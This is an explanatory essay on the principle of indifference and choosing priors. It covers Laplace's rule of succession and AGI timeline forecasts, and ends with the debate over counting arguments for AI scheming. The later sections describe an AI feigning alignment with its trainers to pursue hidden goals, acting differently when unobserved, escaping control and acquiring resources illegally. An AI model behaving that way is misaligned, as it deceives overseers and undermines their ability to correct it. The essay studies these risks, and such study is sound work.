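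A second argument is that the great majority of long sequences of rolls that average 4.5 contain the six faces in nearly the proportions in the table. But this treats every sequence as equally likely before the average is known. That is right for a fair die that happened to roll high but wrong for a die that someone may have altered, and an average of 4.5 over many rolls is strong evidence of alteration. A person who knows that a local shop sells dice with only fours and fives should give a six a probability much lower than 34.7%.

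For a quantity that can take any value in a range, the sum becomes an integral, and the answer depends on which coordinate the person uses. With the original mystery square, maximising the entropy over widths and then over areas brings back the two conflicting answers. The usual correction is to measure entropy relative to a reference density m(x):

H = −∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx

This gives the same result for widths and areas if the person converts m along with p. But if the person knows nothing else, H is largest when p equals m, so the method returns the density the person put in. It can adjust a prior to fit a known average, but the person still has to choose the prior.

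### Putting the even split on the cause

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, starts from a car journey. Sue drove 100 miles in one to two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. Spreading belief evenly over times gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took less than an hour and a half. But it took less than that exactly when Sue averaged more than 66⅔ miles per hour, and spreading belief evenly over speeds gives a probability of 2/3.

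Sometimes one division is obviously more natural than another. If a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, it is natural to divide the possibilities into the 52 cards, so the probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Someone could instead get 1/6 by dividing the possibilities into "a three", "a four" and "something else", and then dividing the fours into "a club" and "not a club". But dividing the possibilities by time seems as natural as dividing them by speed, so Huemer looks for a better test than intuition.

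His rule is to split belief evenly over the variable that comes first in the order of explanation. Causes come before their effects, earlier events before later ones, and the parts of an object before the whole. A fact also comes before anything true in virtue of it, as the arrangement of an object's parts comes before the fact that it is a chair. Sue's speed determines how long 100 miles takes her, so his rule splits belief evenly over speed, and the answer is 2/3.

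Huemer's main aim is to defend learning from experience, and the rule has an advantage here. As the last section described, someone who gives equal credence to every sequence of throws of a drawing pin cannot learn from the throws. But the pin's shape and weight determine its chance of landing point up, and that chance helps to explain the sequence. If someone instead spreads belief evenly over the possible chances, seeing nine throws land point up will raise their credence that the tenth will too.

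The rule depends on a causal story, though, and different stories give different answers. If Sue had to arrive at a set time and chose her speed to suit, the time explains the speed and the answer is 1/2. Someone could also look for a deeper cause than speed, such as the engine's power, which helps determine how fast the car goes. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of the speed, and treating that power as the basic variable gives about 80%.

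| What gets the even split | Probability that the trip took under 1½ hours |
|---|---|
| Time | 50% |
| Logarithm of time or of speed | 58% |
| Speed | 67% |
| Power needed to overcome air resistance | 80% |

The search for deeper causes has no clear stopping point. A variable's values also aren't equally likely just because the variable is a cause. Sue's speed depends on traffic, the speed limit and her habits, and anyone who knew about these would have little reason to treat all speeds as equally likely. Someone with no knowledge of what produced the outcome could not apply the rule at all.

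### Swapping names

In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) states the principle of indifference within formal logic. Suppose someone writes down everything they know as sentences in a formal language and then swaps some of the names. If the new list is logically equivalent to the old one, they know nothing that distinguishes a claim from its swapped version, so the two must have the same probability.

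For a coin, the person knows only that it has two different sides and will land on one of them. Swapping the names of the sides doesn't change what the person knows, so each side has a probability of 1/2. But for Keynes's book of unknown colour, if the only colour word in the language is "red", there is no other name to swap it with, and the probability that the book is red can be anything between 0 and 1. This blocks the argument that red, black and blue each have a probability of 1/2.

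The rule also gives a more cautious answer to the puzzle about a bag of two balls, each black or white. Swapping the balls shows that the two mixed combinations are equally likely. Swapping the colours shows that two black balls are as likely as two white ones. But no swap turns a mixed pair into a matching one, so after someone draws a black ball, the probability that the other is black can be anything from 0 to 1, including 1/2 and 2/3.

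Any known difference between the alternatives, even one that seems irrelevant, can prevent a swap. Swanson considers a single trial that must end in success or failure. If a person knows nothing else, success has a probability of 1/2. If they also know that success is good, swapping "success" and "failure" changes what they know, and the rule no longer determines the probability. They can restore the 1/2 by assuming that the outcome is independent of whether success is good. As with Keynes's iron and tin balls, someone must judge which differences matter before applying the rule.

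For Bertrand's chord problem, Swanson assumes only that the chord's location has some probability distribution, and proves that the rule then requires only that rotating the circle doesn't change the probabilities. Every answer from 0 to 1 is compatible with this requirement. Jaynes got a single answer because he also assumed that the way straws fall across the circle doesn't depend on its size or position.

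Adding a definition can change the result. If all a person knows about a number is that it lies between 0 and 1, the rule does not constrain its distribution. If they then define a second number as one minus the first, swapping the two names doesn't change what they know, so the first number is as likely to be below 1/2 as above it. If the definition instead pairs each number in the bottom third of the range with one in the top two-thirds, the first number has a 1/2 probability of being below 1/3.

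Swanson replies that the definition changes the problem, because the person can no longer tell which of the two numbers was the original. This avoids a contradiction, but people still have to decide which quantities to name, which is much like choosing a partition. Although the rule requires no knowledge of how the outcome comes about, it does not determine the probability for most questions.

### Weighting hypotheses by simplicity

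The last approach favours simple hypotheses instead of giving every hypothesis equal credence, which avoids the trouble that an even split caused with the drawing pin. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, each raven could be black or white. If every pattern of colours that fits the ravens seen so far gets equal credence, the probability that all ravens are black is less than 1 in 10^270. The preference for simple hypotheses, like Huemer's rule, also features in the dispute over which goals an AI would acquire.

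The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the preference for simplicity precise. He treated hypotheses as computer programs and gave a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose "every raven is black" takes 20 bits, while a program for an irregular pattern has to list the colours one by one, at one bit per raven. At first, the irregular patterns together are about a million times as probable as the simple hypothesis. But each black raven rules out half of the remaining irregular patterns. After 20 black ravens, the odds are about even, and after 30 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "every raven is black".

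The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The difference is limited by the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but even with a 20-bit translator, changing the language can make a hypothesis a million times more or less probable relative to a rival. Enough evidence can outweigh that if the rivals predict different observations, but there may be no such evidence for an event with no track record.

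In some cases, no amount of past evidence would help, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with invented colour words. Define "blite" as "black if first seen before 2050, and otherwise white". Every black raven seen so far is also blite, so past sightings cannot decide between "every raven is black" and "every raven is blite", although the two hypotheses make different predictions about every raven first seen from 2050 onwards. Which hypothesis is shorter depends on the language. In English, "every raven is black" is shorter, because the other hypothesis has to mention the date. In a language that has a word for blite but none for black, "every raven is blite" is shorter, and "every raven is black" has to mention the date. A biologist can still reject "every raven is blite", because the genes that control a raven's pigment do not respond to the date on which the bird is first seen, but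 the preference for simplicity was supposed to work without knowledge of how ravens get their colour.

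## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Huemer spreads belief evenly over the drawing pin's possible chances of landing point up. This leads to a simple formula for estimating the chance of an event from a record of past trials. Laplace derived it to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The formula gives an answer even when the record contains no successes, so forecasters often apply it to events that have never happened.

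### The rule of succession

Suppose that every trial in a series has the same unknown probability p of success, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes's rule, the density of belief over p after those failures is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), so the density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

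∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession for a record of failures. After eight failures, the next trial has a 1 in 10 chance of success. If the n trials include s successes, the probability of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), by the research group Epoch AI, explains the formula as adding one "virtual" success and one virtual failure to the real record.

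Each further failure lowers the chance of success on the trial after it. The probability that the next m trials all fail is therefore

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The field of AI began at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. The chance of another 16 years without success was 65/81, or 80%, which left a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

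### Even odds on the first attempt

Before any trials, n is zero and the rule gives a probability of 1/2. By this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considers this far too high, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. In a later note, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, he points out that the rule would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year.

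The problem comes from the uniform prior. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that this prior makes the unknown probability as likely to be between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many things happen only in rare circumstances, so the lower range should get more probability.

The rule is also partition dependent. Nothing about AI research makes a year the natural length of a trial, and if a trial is a month, the chance of AGI in the first year rises from 50% to 92%. Curiously, the choice makes almost no difference once the record is long:

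| Length of a trial | Chance of AGI in the first 10 years | Chance in the next 16 years, after 64 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 19.5% |
| One year | 91% | 19.8% |
| One month | 99% | 20.0% |

The agreement in the last column is no reason to trust the 20%, because all three versions start with much too high a chance of achieving AGI, and only the run of failures lowers it.

### A rule that does not depend on the unit of time

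*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) aims to remove the rule's dependence on the unit of time. In its example, two seismologists estimate the chance that a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake will go another ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because the first gave a quiet decade a prior probability of 1/2 and the second gave it 1/11.

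Sevilla and Erdil replace the chance per trial with a rate, the average number of events per unit of time, and give it a log-uniform prior. This prior has the same form whether people count in months or years. If there have been S events in the T years since the first one on record, not counting that first one, the probability of none in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^−S

But if S is zero, this equals 1, which would mean that something that has never happened never will. This happens because the log-uniform prior allows rates arbitrarily close to zero, and a record with no events cannot rule them out. The same prior failed on the mystery square because nothing ruled out arbitrarily small widths. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add a virtual success, which makes the probability of no event (1 + t/T)^−1. Laplace's rule approaches the same formula as the trials get shorter.

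For AGI, T is 64 and t is 16, so the probability of no AGI by 2036 is 1/1.25, or 80%. The new rule solves the problem of units, but the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 is still 20%. The rule implies that any event that has not yet happened, whether a pandemic or the collapse of a skyscraper, has a 50% chance of happening within a period as long as the record so far. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

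The choice of prior matters less when the event has happened several times. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more between mid-2022 and the start of 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, they got 62% with the log-uniform prior and 76% with Laplace's rule applied to monthly trials. Using the last 14, which go back to 1906, they got 56% with the log-uniform prior and 60% with Laplace's rule applied to yearly trials.

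### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps the structure of Laplace's rule but lets the user choose how likely the first trial is to succeed. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

The formula has two adjustable numbers, and counting the failures requires two more choices:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success assigned to the first attempt, before any record exists. In Laplace's rule, it is 1/2.
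- The number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. If f is 1/100, then 100 failures lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.
- The start time is when failures begin to count, usually 1956.
- The trial definition is the amount of time or effort that counts as one attempt.

Davidson mostly sets v to 1. A much smaller value makes the estimate fall oddly fast after failures. If v were 0.1, 50 failures would cut an estimate of 1/100 to 1/600, although 50 failures are not very surprising when the chance of success is only 1% a year.

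His central value for f is 1/300 when each trial is a calendar year. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of 16 more failures is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which simplifies to 363/379, or 95.8%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 10 years | Chance in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
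|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 1.5% |

If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, 64 failures lower it only to 1/364, so the record hardly changes the estimate. With Laplace's rule, the same failures lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. In his framework, anyone who put that chance well below 5% must have thought, before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

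Davidson chose f by looking at how long comparable projects had taken. One comparison class contains 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that a serious scientific field was trying to achieve, with a median completion time of 75 years. Others include technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He calls the arguments from all these classes fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The answer therefore depends heavily on the choice of comparison class, which critics of AI risk estimates often question.

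A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a first-trial probability makes no sense because AI research has no clear-cut first trial. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but the number can be read more naturally as a guess about how long success will take. If v is 1 and f is 1/300, the framework gives a 50% chance of success within 299 years. Choosing 1/300 therefore amounts to guessing, in 1956, that AGI was as likely to arrive before 2255 as after it.

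### From 4% to 8%

Calendar time may be a poor measure of research effort, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He expected both to grow quickly, which would mean many trials before 2036. His central estimates rose to 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power.

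He then combined the three versions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted sum is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15%, or about 8%. That matches his central estimate, although his full calculation also allows for a later start time and adjusts the weights for the failures so far.

Davidson's low estimate of 1% uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, gives no weight to computing power and assigns a 20% chance to AGI being impossible. His high estimate of 18% uses 1/100, gives most of the weight to researchers and computing power, and mostly starts counting trials in 2000, around when computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain became affordable. The first-trial probability has the largest effect, and the definition of a trial can change the result by a factor of two to four. Davidson set the weights by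 intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% reflects various plausible guesses rather than a statistical margin of error.

### Forecasts in 2026

Davidson asked what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and received only annual updates on the inputs to AI research and the news that AGI did not yet exist. People who could see what AI systems were doing in 2026 generally expected AGI much sooner than his framework suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes forecasts from a panel of AI experts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives much shorter timelines.

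| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, March 2021 | AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
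| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Multiplying the panel's median answers gives a rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the same probability that Davidson gave for 2100.

Forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that people with the same definition and data still reach very different conclusions. The table supports this, because Lifland and colleagues give an earlier date than the panel does, even though their milestone is harder.

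Davidson acknowledged that his framework left out evidence about how close AI was to AGI and how fast it was improving. The newer forecasts rely on that evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, how much AI sped up programmers' work, and AI companies' revenue. In November, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That estimate was the main reason for the shorter timelines.

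In Davidson's framework, none of this progress raises the probability of AGI. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson presented his result as a prior that other evidence could change, so this omission is a reason to consider that evidence too, not a mistake in his calculation.

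Forecasts based on recent trends also have problems. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Three months before METR's estimate, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be accelerating progress as much as that estimate implied. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little progress. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-found solution to such a problem.

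### Quiet records

AI systems show partial progress towards AGI, but a catastrophe may have no partial version to observe. In that case, the only record is the time that has passed without one. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is either 1% or 10% per decade. The probability of a decade without one is 0.99 if the risk is 1% and 0.90 if it is 10%, so such a decade favours the lower risk by a Bayes factor of only 1.1. Someone who started with a credence of 50% in each would end with 52% in the lower one.

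Even a century without a catastrophe favours the lower risk by only 2.6 to 1, and it would take about 240 years to reach 10 to 1. A single catastrophe would favour the higher risk by 10 to 1. These figures hold only if the risk stays constant. If the danger comes from AI systems more capable than any that exist, years without a catastrophe under weaker systems are even less informative.

Laplace's rule can give alarming results when applied to such a record. *A toy model for technological existential risk* compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that causes an existential catastrophe. Humanity has drawn only white balls so far. If it has drawn 100 and will draw another 100, the rule gives a probability of 100/201, or about 50%, that at least one of the new ones is black. This result assumes a prior that gives the first technology a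 50% chance of being black. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 10,000 and one virtual success, the same record gives about 1%.

### Rival frameworks and the same evidence

In 2026, one critic argued that the evidence available before an unprecedented catastrophe cannot settle how likely it is. The critic calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence, lead to similar values. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical even though nobody has seen such an impact, because observations of orbits bear directly on it. The chance of AI catastrophe is said to be different:

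1. People who disagree about AI risk use different frameworks. Each framework makes some futures simple to describe and others complicated, and so gives them different priors.
2. The frameworks predict almost the same observations up to the catastrophe, so the Bayes factor between them stays close to 1.
3. When new evidence does seem relevant, the two sides often interpret it in opposite ways, so it may widen the gap between them.
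4. Each side's probability therefore continues to reflect its starting framework, however much data it collects.

Suppose one framework implies a 90% chance of catastrophe and another implies 1%. Someone with 80% credence in the first framework should put the overall chance at 72%, while someone with 20% credence in it should put the chance at 19%. If the Bayes factor between the frameworks is always 1, these figures never change. If the evidence favoured the second framework by 1,000 to 1, both people would end up close to 1%.

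The conclusion follows if the second step is true, but that step is doubtful. Someone can make any framework fit past observations by adding an exception for the future, as Goodman did with "blite". An astronomer could propose that gravity will change in 2050, and no observation so far would count against it, but other astronomers would dismiss it as unreasonable. The asteroid risk therefore counts as canonical partly because astronomers agree on which frameworks are reasonable. AI researchers don't agree to the same extent, but that could change.

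People with rival views of AI may also make different predictions about events short of catastrophe, such as whether a model will behave differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching. Researchers can test that. Forecasts of AGI's arrival show that evidence can change the views of people who disagree. Before METR's estimate, the highest probability any forecaster in the November update gave to an AI that could replace the best human researchers before 2029 was 50%. Afterwards, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027. But METR's estimate concerned the speed of progress, and a person can expect AGI sooner without thinking it more dangerous. The critic's argument is therefore stronger for the risk from AGI than for its date.

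The critic also argues that some definitions of catastrophe make a precise probability impossible. For instance, nobody could ever confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential" by watching events, because humanity might still recover later. This is a good objection to that definition, but it does not apply to human extinction by 2100.

As a remedy, the critic proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs and on how each sign would change their estimates. One suggested sign is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources without human direction. Suppose the pessimists' framework gives this a 20% chance of happening within five years and the optimists' framework gives it 2%. If it happened in that time, the evidence would favour the pessimists by 10 to 1, whereas five years without it would favour the optimists by only about 1.2 to 1.

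## Counting the goals an AI might have

Without a record of past events to learn from, some people count possibilities instead. In a counting argument, they infer that X is likely because there are more possibilities of kind X. The most debated example in AI safety concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its trainers' aims so that it can pursue other goals later. A skilful schemer would pass most tests of its motives, so good behaviour alone cannot rule scheming out.

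In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that is somewhat more capable than a human, pursues goals coherently, understands how its developers are training it, and was trained by standard methods on varied, lengthy real-world tasks. Much of his concern comes from the thought that a great many goals would lead such an AI to scheme.

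### The strict argument and the hazy one

An AI of this kind is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the network earns a higher score, or reward. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward an AI for getting gold coins. The AI will do well if it wants gold coins, if it wants something that almost always comes with them, or if it wants the reward itself. It will also do well if it wants the future to contain as many paperclips as possible, provided it realises that getting coins now will stop its developers from changing its goals and let it gain power later. The same is true if it wants staples, or almost anything else. What he calls the strict counting argument generalises from this case:

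1. An AI that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can earn a high reward with a very wide range of long-term goals, if scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. In that sense, more of the possible high-reward AIs are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will therefore probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. It would follow if training were equally likely to produce each possible AI, but gradient descent may favour one kind over another. He compares this to guessing where Bob ate dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The probability that Bob ate Chinese food is 10/11, or about 91%, if we split our belief evenly over restaurants, and 50% if we split it evenly over the two cuisines. Both figures are too high if Bob much prefers Mexican food.

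Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming while earning a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone has a good explanation of why training would avoid all of those ways. The number of goals still matters. An AI might also perform well because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but he would give that possibility less weight because it requires one peculiar goal. He admits that the hazy argument is unprincipled, and that his intuition may partly reflect how often the people around him discuss scheming. The argument doesn't produce a number, so his 25% estimate is a judgment.

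### Four-digit addition

In February 2024, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They began with a parody in which training should produce a neural network that merely memorises its training problems. To answer new problems correctly, a network must compute a fairly specific function (a rule that assigns an answer to each input), while a network that only memorises can give any answers to new problems. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise.

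Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 such numbers, which makes 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions from pairs to sums is therefore 19,999^100,000,000, which has about 430 million digits. The network trains on 992 problems. If a function must answer those correctly, the number of possible functions falls to 19,999^99,999,008, which still has about 430 million digits.

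These remaining functions include every possible combination of answers to the other problems. For any new problem, only 1 in 19,999 of these functions gives the right answer. The share that gets more than half of the new problems right is roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000, which was too small for the software Belrose and Pope used. As with the drawing pin, someone who gave every function equal credence could learn nothing from the examples and would expect the trained network to do no better than guessing.

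Real networks do generalise to new addition problems. The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better. Networks generalise even though they are able to memorise the training examples instead. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks scored almost perfectly in training but below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary gradient descent found a network that scored 98.5%, although many of the networks that generalised badly had similar parameters.

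Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which they reject altogether. They argue that dice land on each face equally often because people make them that way, and that the principle fails even for a die if we divide the possibilities by its angle of rest, since dice almost never rest on a corner. The parody refutes the view that all functions that fit the training data are equally likely. It is less damaging to White's conditional version of the principle, because what engineers know about neural networks gives reason to expect functions that generalise.

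### Do goals explain behaviour?

A defender of the strict argument could say that it makes more sense to count goals than functions. Huemer's rule splits belief evenly over the possibilities that come first in the order of explanation. If an AI's goals explain its behaviour, the rule lets us count goals but not answers to addition problems, so the parody no longer applies.

Belrose and Pope reply that a network first learns many habits suited to particular situations, and people describe it as having a goal when those habits form a pattern. They compare this with a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots are flies, a frog with either aim catches the same food, so Fodor concluded that natural selection could not favour one aim over the other. Belrose and Pope think that the frog has no precise inner aim for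 selection to favour, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it flexibly. Suppose a hospital's software generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. As it searches more plans, it will probably find some that fool the second program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it is unlikely to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery.

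In his reply, Carlsmith gave the example of buying a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there. His representation of that goal explains the purchase. If an AI plans in the same way, its goals will explain its behaviour too. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a loose sense, but his 25% estimate was made on the assumption that they have goals in a stronger sense.

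This dispute matters less than it seems. Two AIs may behave identically throughout training and then behave differently when given a real chance to escape human control. Someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behaviour can describe this as a difference in behaviour, but still has to work out which behaviour training will produce.

### From a bad argument to a low probability

Belrose and Pope conclude that scheming is very unlikely to arise spontaneously in future AI systems, and suggest a credence of "perhaps 0.1% or less". This conclusion doesn't follow from rejecting the counting argument. If the number of Chinese restaurants is no guide to where Bob ate, we have one less reason to think he ate Chinese food, but that doesn't justify being 99.9% sure that he didn't.

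A figure that low needs evidence that training works against scheming, and Belrose and Pope briefly mention some. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. The point about long reasoning is weaker now that AI systems are much better at long tasks. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, notes that leading models' ability to complete such tasks is growing exponentially, and that this may make them more capable of scheming.

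Carlsmith accepts that his reasoning would have given substantial weight to memorisation before anyone had trained a large network, and he thinks that would have been reasonable. A person who knew about the paradoxes of indifference but nothing about neural networks should not have been very surprised if the networks had memorised. An argument from ignorance will sometimes give a high probability to something that turns out to be false.

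Carlsmith extended the restaurant example to show that one such failure proves little. A town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We guess that Bob spent his free afternoon at the cinema, then learn that he played golf. That tells us he likes golf, but we should still think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. Carlsmith also asked what his critics would say about a murder in a town of 1,000 people, with no clue to the culprit. Nobody designed the town to work like a die, yet it seems right to spread belief widely over the residents.

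This reply refutes the claim that the count is worthless, but the golf example makes the two questions look more separate than they are. Gradient descent determines both whether a network memorises and what goals it acquires. It has repeatedly produced the less numerous kind of function, so we should expect the number of possible goals of each kind to be a poor guide to which goals it produces. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about which networks gradient descent favours would quickly outweigh the count, but he says his critics have not identified a property that generalising networks share and schemers lack. One candidate is simplicity, but some people think simplicity favours schemers.

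### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, when a sound argument should count programs or the settings of a network's parameters. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others.

Suppose that a program is a string of 100 bits and that the training data lie on a straight line. A program for the line needs 20 bits and ignores the other 80, so 2^80 strings produce the line. A program that memorises the data needs 60 bits to store them, and the other 40 determine its predictions elsewhere. There are 2^40 such strings, each giving different predictions. The functions that memorise the data outnumber the line by 2^40 to one, but the programs for the line outnumber the programs that memorise by the same ratio, about a trillion to one. Counting programs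 therefore gives the correct prediction that networks generalise.

Hubinger argued that the same method can favour scheming. Suppose another string of bits specifies an AI's goal. If specifying the goal the developers intended takes 30 bits and specifying "some long-term goal" takes 10, with the remaining bits free to determine which long-term goal, then random strings produce long-term goals 2^20 (about a million) times as often as the intended goal. If the lengths are swapped, the intended goal is more common by the same factor. Hubinger expects the long-term goal to need fewer bits, but acknowledges that others could dispute this.

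Belrose answered that gradient descent works differently from choosing programs at random, and that nobody had shown that conclusions about one apply to the other. Hubinger said he would be happy to count the settings of real networks, but that researchers do not understand them well enough to do it effectively. Hubinger's objection corrects the parody, but it doesn't provide a count of schemers because the numbers needed are unknown.

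Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, later argued that counting and simplicity are two versions of the same argument. The list "the goal is aardvark", "the goal is abacus" and so on has many more entries than a list with only "the goal is helpfulness". The unfinished instruction "the goal is" is also shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever is in the computer's memory can complete it. A shorter specification leaves more bits free, so more programs satisfy it. Byrnes concluded that neither version, properly stated, predicts that networks will memorise.

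He also answered the objection that deception is complicated. A random network cannot deceive anyone, but the question is about powerful AI, which by assumption can already plan and deceive. He granted that deception takes extra computation, which makes it somewhat less likely, and that counting goals provides almost no evidence about systems that cannot scheme.

The equivalence holds for priors that halve a program's weight with each extra bit. But the length of a description depends on the language, as with Goodman's "blite". The relevant language here is whatever a trained network uses internally, and a network that has learned from human writing probably already has a concept of helpfulness. Carlsmith imagines a network with 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them, so specifying the right goal might take 50 extra parameters out of a trillion.

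He thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires would use a larger share of the network's resources. If a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in a row and needs ten of them to decide to play along with training, it uses 0.1% of its computation on that decision. On this comparison, training should favour the honest AI. But although 50 bits are a trivial share of the network's capacity, they change the odds by a factor of 2^50 under a prior that halves with each bit. Choosing between these two ways of treating the bits requires knowing how gradient descent works in practice.

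### Bertrand's chord and the space of minds

In an online exchange in May 2026, one writer compared counting an AI's goals to Bertrand's chord problem, in which the probability depends on what we treat as equally likely. A trained AI is very complicated, and goals are only one way to describe it. Treating all goals as equally likely is like treating all possible midpoints of the chord as equally likely. Another description of the same AIs could give friendly ones a much larger share of the probability.

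A commenter replied that the choice of description hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share under almost any description that doesn't build them in. If someone set the parameters of an enormous network at random, a few of the results might be superintelligent, but hardly any of those would be friendly. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments. Perhaps only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs in many intelligent animals. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that produces friendliness as reliably.

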